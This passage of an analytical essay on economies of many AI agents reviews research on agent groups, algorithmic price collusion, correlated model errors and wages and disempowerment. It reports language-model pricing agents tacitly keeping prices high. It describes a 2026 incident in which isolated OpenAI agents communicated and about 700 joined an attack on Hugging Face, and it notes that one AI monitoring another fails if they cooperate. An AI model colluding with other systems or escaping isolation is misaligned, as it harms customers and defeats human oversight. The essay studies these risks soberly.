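| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all tasks and kinds of group. Financial analysis, the example Tomašev and colleagues chose, suits groups because one agent can read filings while another follows the news. But crafting an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

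Groups tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. By Kim and colleagues' measure, groups whose members worked separately also amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work. The models date from 2025. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 problems each, so the small differences in the table mean little. If the 45% pattern holds, better models will make groups less useful on today's tasks, but developers will also try them on harder ones.

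Groups of agents often look better than single agents in studies because they get more computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of tokens to think with, on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of group averaged 38.0%. Groups led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

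Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the full record does. In practice, models make poor use of very long or cluttered records, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up there.

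The theorem assumes that one agent could see everything, which is rarely true in an economy. A bank's agent can see its customers' accounts, a hospital's agent can see patient records, and the law may forbid either agent from sharing this information. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that markets are valuable because prices let people act on knowledge that nobody could gather in one place. Groups of agents would therefore exist even if a single agent with all the information would reason better.

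In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a small market on Hayek's principle. At each step, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation bid to act, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If one agent bids 2 to gather data, and another then bids 3 to analyse it and earns a reward of 10, the first profits by 1 and the second by 7. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and bankrupt ones disappear.

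On a financial research test, a market of agents with one tool each started at 45% and reached 60% after 30 practice tasks. A single agent with all four tools scored 45%. The scores on this test are all multiples of five, which suggests it had only about 20 questions, so the gain may be just three more correct answers. In mathematics, the market's best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for the single agent, but the market's average was only 43.9%. Markets of agents can evidently work, but these results don't show that they reliably beat one good agent.

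### Doubts about a single AGI

Many doubts about AGI concern what one model can do. Even if they are justified, a network of agents, databases and ordinary programs might still do most cognitive work, so planning for general ability may still be needed even if no single system becomes an AGI. Agents that trade and negotiate can also cause problems for one another long before they or their network become general.

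A network can't easily make up for an ability that all its members lack. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. This supports Karpathy's objection, and connecting a thousand such models wouldn't obviously help. But the market that Qi and colleagues built did improve with practice by replacing unsuccessful agents and keeping successful ones, although the parameters of its underlying model never changed. In mathematics, its score rose from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%. However, the agents had started with deliberately restricted abilities, and on average they still finished behind the single agent, so this answer to Karpathy is possible but far from proven.

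### Why there might be only one after all

Yudkowsky's expectation would become much more plausible again if AI research sped up sharply, which present estimates can't rule out. The close race of the past two years happened while people did most of the research, so it is weak evidence of how long leads would last once they no longer do. A leader could also keep its best model private and use it only to build the next one, so its rivals would have nothing to copy.

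The cost of training might also leave only one company at the frontier. If the largest training runs need several gigawatts of power, few companies will be able to pay for them, and one bad year could force a competitor out. So far, followers have come close to the leaders with much less computation. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier with about eleven times as much, although Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. But followers benefit from published methods and sometimes train on the answers of leading models. A leading company could take away part of this advantage if it stopped releasing its models.

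A few companies could hold most of the power even if there were many agents. If three companies supplied the models behind nearly all agents, any one of them could change the behaviour of millions of agents with a single update, or cut off a customer's competitors. Open-weight models limit this power only while they are good enough to replace the closed ones. Power can also be concentrated in a patchwork, because whoever runs the coordinating program decides which agents get work.

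Thousands of copies of one model might also behave as a single system. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies can exchange information very quickly, and that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people can't do this. A company staffed by copies might therefore grow much larger than any firm today before it became unmanageable, and it could absorb work that separate firms now do for one another.

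Copies that work for different owners are a harder case. Their instructions, information and rewards differ enough to make them bargain against each other. But they have the same training, so they will tend to make the same mistakes and may favour the same outcomes when their instructions leave room for choice. If these shared tendencies are stronger than the instructions, a market with a million agents could contain only a handful of independent decision-makers.

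## What can go wrong among many systems even if each one works as intended?

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, checking that each follows its user's instructions, refuses dangerous requests and makes few mistakes. But when an agent trades or negotiates with other agents, the result also depends on what those agents do. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out in 2025 that no framework required or even enabled laboratories to test their agents against one another's.

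In a small experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each driver followed its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault. Two AGI systems would probably solve this particular problem if they had a moment to talk, but agents don't always have time to do so.

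### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for cases where agents want the same thing but choose incompatible actions. In a conflict, agents have different goals and reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where we want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

More capable AI should reduce miscoordination, because avoiding it only requires agents to understand one another. It could make conflict and collusion worse, because these come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. In a 2024 experiment, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models as agents sharing resources such as a fishing lake. An agent earns more by catching more fish, but if they all do this, the fish die out. Even the best model sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.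 Newer models may well do better, so this result is weak evidence about AGI, but more capable agents would still have an incentive to overfish.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. Four of them matter most in markets:

- **Information asymmetries:** a seller's agent may know that a used car is sound, but the buyer's agent can't trust its word and refuses a good deal.
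- **Network effects:** a fault can spread from agent to agent or affect many at once. When GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles again and again, the share of factual questions it could answer from them fell from 96% to under 60% by the eighth version.
- **Selection pressures:** firms keep the agents that earn the most, whatever trait brings in the money.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that react to one another can push prices far from any sensible level.

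The other three are emergent agency (a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has), multi-agent security (an attack on one agent can reach the rest), and difficulties with commitment and trust.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Suppose two shops let agents set their prices every day. If both keep prices high, each earns 10 a day. An agent that undercuts the other earns 15 that day, but this starts a price war in which each earns 5 a day from then on. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on tomorrow's profit compared with today's, so that a profit two days away has a weight of δ². Keeping prices high is worth

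10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth

15 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping prices high is worth at least as much as undercutting when δ is 0.5 or more. With δ = 0.9, keeping prices high is worth 100 and undercutting 60. With δ = 0.2, the values are 12.5 and 16.25.

The price war has to last long enough to deter undercutting. If it lasted one day, an agent that undercut would gain 5 today and lose 5 tomorrow, so undercutting would be profitable whenever δ was below 1. A two-day war is long enough if δ is at least about 0.62.

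Automatic pricing makes these conditions easier to meet. At an interest rate of 5% a year, profit earned tomorrow is worth about 99.99% as much as the same profit today. An agent can detect a rival's price cut within seconds, while a human shopkeeper might miss it for weeks. Neither agent has to send a message or agree to anything.

But the calculation shows only that high prices can last. Low prices can too, because an agent that expects its rival to charge little does best by charging little itself. We can't tell from theory which of these outcomes real agents will reach, so economists have run experiments.

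### Experiments with pricing agents

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price and corrects its estimates with experience. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts by lowering their own prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so sceptics doubted that firms would use them.

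That objection doesn't apply to language models, which are already trained when deployed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 periods. Each period, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could see the previous 100 periods and leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or that the competitor was a machine.

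Each unit cost 1 to supply. Under the experiment's demand formula, two competing firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and make about 50% more profit than the two combined. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, neither of which would look suspicious to a lawyer. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

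To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, which led the agent to set substantially higher prices. Such warnings therefore do raise prices, as the calculation above would suggest, but they appear in so few sentences that they may not be the main cause. A later version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

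Pricing agents do not always keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers, which makes undercutting especially tempting. When every pairing of seven conventional learning programs ran for ten million periods, 25 of the 28 markets ended up at competitive prices. Language models reached competitive prices only in some arrangements. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Those that received a summary of their own results and chose a mixture of prices every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive level. A regulator therefore could not predict prices from the model and its instructions alone.

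Using different agents can reduce collusion on price, but not reliably. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that identical agents that care about future profits keep prices high, and differences between the agents usually weaken this effect. But in its pairings of a larger model with a smaller one, the larger sometimes set a high price and the smaller followed it. Agents can also avoid competition without fixing a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), simulated firms that sold several products divided the market between them.

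These markets had no new competitors, powerful customers or courts. The best evidence from a real market concerns simpler software. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins over the wholesale price then rose by 9% where stations had competitors and by 28% where there were only two stations, which would turn a margin of 10 cents a litre into 12.8 cents. Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

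We can't tell from this evidence whether AGI systems would collude. They might find better ways to win customers from one another, or better recognize that price wars reduce profits. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers that points towards the second possibility. Those with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills overestimated the profit from undercutting.

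### Cooperation that nobody asked for

Outside markets, agents can also cooperate against their developers' wishes. The clearest case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents joined forces without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had begun to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

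These agents were not working as OpenAI intended, so the case is partly a failure of individual systems. They also all came from one company, and agents with rival owners might have had less reason to help one another. But the case weakens the assumption that developers can keep agents independent just by running them separately. This matters for safety because some developers use one AI system to check another's work, and that check fails if the two cooperate.

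### A thousand agents with the same fault

Agents can fail together without cooperating. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 payment agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day and staff can correct their mistakes. If the agents are copies that react identically to the same bad input, they all fail together on about one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days.

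| | 1,000 independent agents | 1,000 copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that all fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

Backup agents add less protection when they share the same weaknesses. If three independent agents check a payment and each misses 1% of frauds, all three miss one fraud in a million. Three copies with the same blind spot miss one in a hundred, no better than a single agent. Testing one agent gives the same result in both cases, because it measures only the 1% miss rate.

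Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents built on the same model get the same forecasting questions wrong. The correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. A standard formula converts the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent agents:

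effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten agents this gives about 1.4. Even a million agents would count as fewer than 1.5, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

Buying models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers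 may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. A fair comparison would test whether the models share more errors than equally good human forecasters do.

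AGI systems should make fewer mistakes than today's models, so they might fail together less often. But if errors keep becoming more alike as accuracy improves, a larger share of the remaining failures will affect many systems at once. Shared errors would also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains that AI shoppers' mistakes do little harm to prices if each shopper is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. But if millions of shopping agents favour the same marketplace for no good reason, prices stop reflecting what people want.

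### Programs that react to one another

In 2011, two sellers' programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.27 every round. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million after 52 rounds. Nobody bought the book at that price, so the mistake was harmless.

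A feedback loop among trading programs did more damage. On May 6, 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion within 15 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same time the day before. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers, though they didn't cause it. A program that sells when prices fall can protect its owner, but if many do so at once, each sale pushes prices lower and triggers more sales. A temporary halt in trading helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of their losses.

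Those programs could only trade, so the crash is poor evidence about how an AGI would behave. A more general system might recognise a panic and wait, or realise that the others were about to sell and try to sell first. But the crash does show that systems without general intelligence can produce dangerous feedback.

### Markets run by agents

Researchers have also built small markets in which language models do all the buying and selling. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistants shopping for users received proposals from businesses' agents. Depending on the model and conditions, they chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time and the third almost never. A single assistant with this habit costs its user a little money, but if all assistants have it, businesses gain more from answering quickly than from offering a better price, so they stop competing on price. Developers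 could probably fix this by instructing assistants to wait for several offers, but someone has to notice the problem first, and a test with only one seller wouldn't reveal it.

Agents may also behave differently from people under the same rules. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) placed LLM agents in the set-up of a 2011 experiment with human participants, in which sellers knew more than buyers about what the buyers needed, as car mechanics often do. Only 50 to 60% of the human sellers took part in trade. Participation was generally higher among agents and often close to 100%, but trade was much more concentrated. Some seller agents traded at a loss when their instructions favoured the efficiency of the whole market. A rule that works well for people might therefore fail among agents, or vice versa.

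In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents based on five models hired one another for jobs such as data analysis and document editing. The hiring agent collected sealed bids, chose a contractor and inspected the finished work. It had to pay at least half the winning bid, but could decide whether to pay the rest. If the bid was 10, the agent would keep the most money from that job by paying 5, even for perfect work. Its only reasons to pay in full were the contractor's future cooperation and the market's records of past payments.

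Liu and colleagues found that the agents made gains from trade but kept having trouble over payment. Some agents specialised in offering jobs and others in doing them, and pairs formed lasting relationships. Small changes in the rules also had unintended effects across the market. The study used cheap models and only 25 agents, so its results are not a reliable forecast of an AGI economy. They are more useful as a warning that a market rule may do more than its designer intended.

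### Why everyone might drop the same safeguard

Suppose two firms use agents to approve loans, and a person reviews every decision. If both firms keep the reviews, each earns 10. A firm that drops them can answer faster and more cheaply, so it earns 13 while its competitor earns 6. If both drop them, mistakes and lost trust leave each with 8. Whatever the competitor does, a firm earns more by dropping the reviews (13 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 6). Both firms therefore end up with 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept the reviews.

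AI developers face a similar choice about how long to test a new model, which is why OpenAI complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing what its competitors were doing. Users face a similar choice too. If buyers' assistants take the first offer they receive, as in *Magentic Marketplace*, a seller that waits for human approval loses the sale. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act on their own to have an advantage over those that wait for people. Competition in financial trading already requires programs that are much faster than their human supervisors.

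Hadfield and Koh describe how the same pressure could affect bargaining. Suppose a deal would create $100 for two people to share, and each tells their agent to accept no less than $60. Either instruction might work against a more flexible agent, but together they prevent the deal and both people get nothing. A human negotiator can make the same threat but may give in when the deal is about to collapse, while an owner can build an agent that won't.

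Competition doesn't always eliminate good behaviour. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later generations inherited the more successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents began at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. The experiment used older models and only one game, but the results suggest that training affects how well cooperation survives.

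The threat of retaliation that keeps prices high can also preserve safeguards. If the two lenders could see each other's reviews, each might keep its own because the other would retaliate if it stopped. However, a firm can see its competitor's prices but usually not its internal checks, so it may drop its own reviews just because it suspects that its competitor already has.

### Can markets, firms and courts cope?

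People also collude, panic and cut corners, and societies have long had ways to deal with this. Competition authorities prosecute cartels, customers avoid sellers with bad reputations, and courts make firms pay for harm. The firm that runs an agent can still be fined or sued. Fish and colleagues quote an American Justice Department official who warned companies this year that "'The model did it' is not compliance." These checks are a strong reason to doubt that disaster will follow as soon as agents trade with one another.

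Agents can be easier to investigate than people. An authority can't restart a manager's career to see what she would have done if she had feared a price war, but Fish and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on their pricing agents. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might read each other's code before making a deal, to check how the other would act. That could let honest agents trust strangers, but it would also help colluding agents.

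In most countries, the law forbids competitors from agreeing to keep prices high, but it allows a firm to watch a competitor's prices and decide on its own not to undercut them. This gap did limited harm while people found it hard to cooperate without an agreement. If AI agents do so routinely, customers could pay cartel prices without anyone having broken the law.

Speed puts more strain on these institutions. A cartel case can take years, while the flash crash took 15 minutes. Compensation helps if a bad agent costs one customer some money, but it helps less if a cascade of errors has already bankrupted the firm that should pay.

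Protections that rely on systems acting independently are weaker when the systems are copies of one another. An insurer can cover 1,000 independent agents with small reserves because it expects about ten claims a day. If one fault can produce 1,000 claims at once, it needs far larger reserves for the same average loss. Competition authorities usually count firms when they judge whether a market is competitive, but ten firms that use the same model to set prices may behave more like one or two.

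Anonymity weakens both reputation and law as checks on agents. A human trader who cheats usually has a name, an address and something to lose, but an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity within seconds. If its model is open-weight, no developer can switch it off. A court can hold the owner responsible only if someone can identify the owner.

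## What happens to people's incomes and influence in such an economy?

Even agents that never collude, panic or cheat could leave people worse off by doing their work for much less. The effect on wages depends partly on how many such systems there are. Suppose one company owns the only system that can keep accounts as well as a human bookkeeper, who charges $25 an hour. The company can charge $24 and keep most of the savings, and if it has few chips, most firms will go on employing people. But if any company with chips can run copies of such a system, each has a reason to undercut the others as long as the price is above its costs. The price of bookkeeping then falls towards the cost of running a copy, and human bookkeepers have to accept that price or find other work.

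### What a copy earns

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) makes this argument about uploads, which are software copies of human brains. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to copy herself if each copy can earn enough to find life worth living. She keeps making copies until wages fall to the lowest level a copy would accept. Even a few such lawyers would lower the wage for everyone. There would be more lawyers in total, but many of the previous ones would lose their jobs, and a large share of the profession could be copies of one person.

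Thomas Malthus predicted in 1798 that population growth would keep human wages near subsistence. According to Econlib, the prediction was colossally wrong about people but fits minds that can be copied like software.

AI agents may not care whether life is worth living, so their price can fall only to what they cost. Hanson told Gizmodo that a copy's wage would cover the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to attract a second good competitor. Suppose hardware and electricity cost $0.80 per hour of bookkeeping. If training costs $100 million and the copies work a billion hours in total, training adds $0.10 an hour. Another $0.10 to attract a competitor brings the price to $1.

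Wages could rise before they fall. In Hanson's model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only a few jobs and make people more productive in the rest, so wages rise with output. Once machines do most jobs, wages fall with the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years, which would cut an hourly wage of $40 to $1.25 within ten years. Meanwhile, the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. He cited a projection that growth would reach roughly this speed around 2025, but it did not.

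### A recent model

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages. He assumes AGI can do every useful kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. In his model, markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute each receive what they add to output. Doubling both compute and labour doubles output.

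Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary. Companies eventually automate all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Total wages are AH, and people's share of income is H/(Q + H). If Q equals H, people receive half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, they receive 1%, although their wages are the same as before.

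Wages stay above zero in this model because each worker saves compute that can produce something elsewhere. But wages can't rise above the cost of replacing the worker. Supplementary jobs pay less than that, since otherwise companies would automate them.

The world is probably a long way from this limit. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough, because a bookkeeping program doesn't have to simulate a brain. A more efficient program would lower H, and therefore the most a bookkeeper could earn.

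Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that he starts from an economy with no automation, so the proof doesn't show that workers would gain compared with today. In the past, wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. A rise in total wages would also do little for people whose own wages fell.

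Scarce resources are a more serious problem for the proof. Restrepo concedes that it fails if the zone without AGI must compete for other limited inputs. Farmers there would need land, for example, and the owner of a solar farm might outbid them for it. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. But Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if production needs inputs that investment can't quickly increase, each extra worker, human or machine, adds less output than the one before. Wages could then fall below what a person needs to survive.

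### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have something worth selling because even an AGI has better and worse uses for its time. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin illustrate this argument with people and ants, who might still have something to trade even though people are far more capable.

Suppose an AI can either earn $100 an hour doing research or process 10 forms an hour, while a person can process 2. Each form the AI processes costs its owner $10 in forgone research, so the owner gains by paying a person up to $20 an hour to do the forms instead. Now suppose companies build so many chips that another hour of AI research is worth only $5. Each form then costs $0.50 in forgone research, and the person can earn at most $1 an hour, although she works as fast as before. If checking her work costs $2 an hour,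 nobody will hire her.

So comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. The person's $1 would buy as much as $20 did if everything she buys also became 20 times cheaper. Software and legal advice might become that cheap, but land probably wouldn't.

AI might also process the forms. Restrepo points out that if only people did this work, the supply of processed forms would stay fixed while the supply of research kept growing. An economy that needed both would therefore use AI for both, and people would again compete with it directly.

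People's prospects are much better if machines are only imperfect substitutes for them. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains that wages can then be high even if machines could produce everything alone. Let K be the amount of machine work and L the amount of human work. Output might be K + L if the two are interchangeable, or (√K + √L)² if each makes the other more productive.

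| K for each unit of L | Wage if interchangeable | People's share of income | Wage if not quite interchangeable | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 101 | 1% |

People's share of income becomes very small in both cases, but in the second their wages rise about fiftyfold. Which case is closer to the truth depends largely on how much customers value human work for its own sake. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom fans watch because they are human. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Most parents wouldn't, so the demand for human work is probably real but limited to certain services. Hanson's model makes an exception for such services, and wages can keep rising with the economy if people keep spending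 a fixed share of the economy's output on them.

### Would strong agents trade with weak ones?

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a more extreme conclusion with a model in which a fixed amount of money circulates among agents. Each agent divides its money between its own products and other agents' products, aiming to maximize its long-run benefit per round.

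Suppose agent A gets a benefit of a for each dollar it spends on its own products and b for each dollar it spends on agent B's. Suppose also that B buys everything from A. If A buys everything from B, it has half the money on average and gets b/2 per round. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and gets a. Buying from B is worthwhile for A only if b is at least twice a. The same condition applies to B, so they trade only if each at least doubles its benefit per dollar by buying from the other.

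Cai and colleagues then consider two strong AI agents and two weaker human ones. They assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one, so the strong agents never buy from the weak ones. A weak agent that buys from a strong one never gets its money back and eventually runs out. In equilibrium the two groups don't trade, so the weak agents gain nothing from the strong ones.

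This result depends heavily on the fixed benefit per dollar, because it prevents anyone from cutting prices. The person in the earlier example gets work by charging less than $10 a form. If weak agents could do this, they might offer better value than the strong ones, and the theorem would no longer apply. In the model, agents also value the distant future as much as today and never change how they divide their spending, whereas people buy medicine when they are ill even if the money never comes back. Cai and colleagues plan to add discounting and a growing money supply in later work.

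The theorem is therefore weak evidence that trade would stop. But people who sell nothing to the owners of AI can keep buying from them only while they have savings, property or payments from the state.

### Employment so far

Few of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in 2026 had seen AI affect employment at their firms, but it may be affecting young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% in relative terms. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the decline.

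These findings neither confirm nor refute the models, which mainly describe an economy where AI can do nearly all work and chips are plentiful. In Hanson's model, wages rise as long as machines do only a few jobs, and in Restrepo's, some groups can lose income during the transition while others gain. Labour's share of national income would be a better test. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), it has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century. A long fall in this share, with wages increasingly following the price of compute, would be good evidence for the models.

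### Influence without work

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about power than income. They argue that states and firms serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on them. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting products, but they also have influence because the institutions need them to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did all this work, elections might continue, but a government would risk much less by ignoring what voters wanted.

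Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that lived on taxes from data centres might behave the same way.

In this scenario, firms that keep people in charge lose business to faster competitors, and the winners can use their profits to lobby against rules that protect human work. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or even disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or companies stop producing what people need because other customers pay more. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could end in human extinction.

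Governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. This is a real danger, but people who live on state payments aren't always powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that states still rely on human officials and soldiers. How much influence people keep probably depends largely on how strong their country's institutions are before they lose their economic value.

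*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the paper's scenario, notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while firms still needed people for a tenth of their work, those weak links would leave workers with considerable bargaining power. The step from lost influence to extinction is also less well supported than the rest of the argument. If people kept just one per cent of an economy a hundred times as large as today's, they would have as much as everything they produce now, and could easily afford food unless land and energy prices rose almost as fast as the economy grew.

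### Who owns the systems?

If wages become a small part of income, people's living standards will depend mostly on what they own or what the state pays them. In a town of 100 households, for example, suppose AI systems earn $95 million a year and wages add $5 million, or $50,000 per household. If five households own the systems, each receives another $19 million, and the other 95 live on their wages. If all households own equal shares, each receives $950,000 on top of its wages. State ownership could produce the same incomes as equal shares, but only if the government paid out all earnings every year.

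The value of different assets depends on competition among AI developers. If the price of AI work falls close to its cost, companies that train models earn little, and most of the money goes to whoever owns the chips, power plants and land. If a few developers keep prices high, through collusion or because they have no serious rivals, they keep more of the money. Hadfield and Koh give one reason why there might be few developers. Agents produce data as they work, and a firm can use that data to improve all copies of its agents at once, so the largest firm may also have the lowest costs.

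Widespread household ownership of capital would solve much of the income problem. In Hanson's model, people's consumption can rise quickly even while wages collapse, provided they keep a fixed share of all capital. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan similarly expects people to live well above subsistence because they will own much more than their labour. But many households own very little now and would have to acquire assets before their wages fell. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) models an economy where only capitalists and skilled workers save. In the model, automation speeds up growth but increases inequality, and real wages fall and can take generations to recover.

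A government could give everyone shares, but people can sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many soon sold theirs cheaply. Even people who keep their property may lose influence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is only partly discouraging, since many aristocrats remained rich.

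Restrepo suggests that the state could pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. People could not sell off their right to such payments cheaply, but a government could cut them. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved it to help close a budget deficit. Private ownership by a few carries a similar political risk. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI firms might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not even receive what they add to output. Households with both a public payment and their own shares would be safer than those with only one, because they would still have some income if the government cut the payment or the shares lost value.

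## What would planning for many systems consist of?

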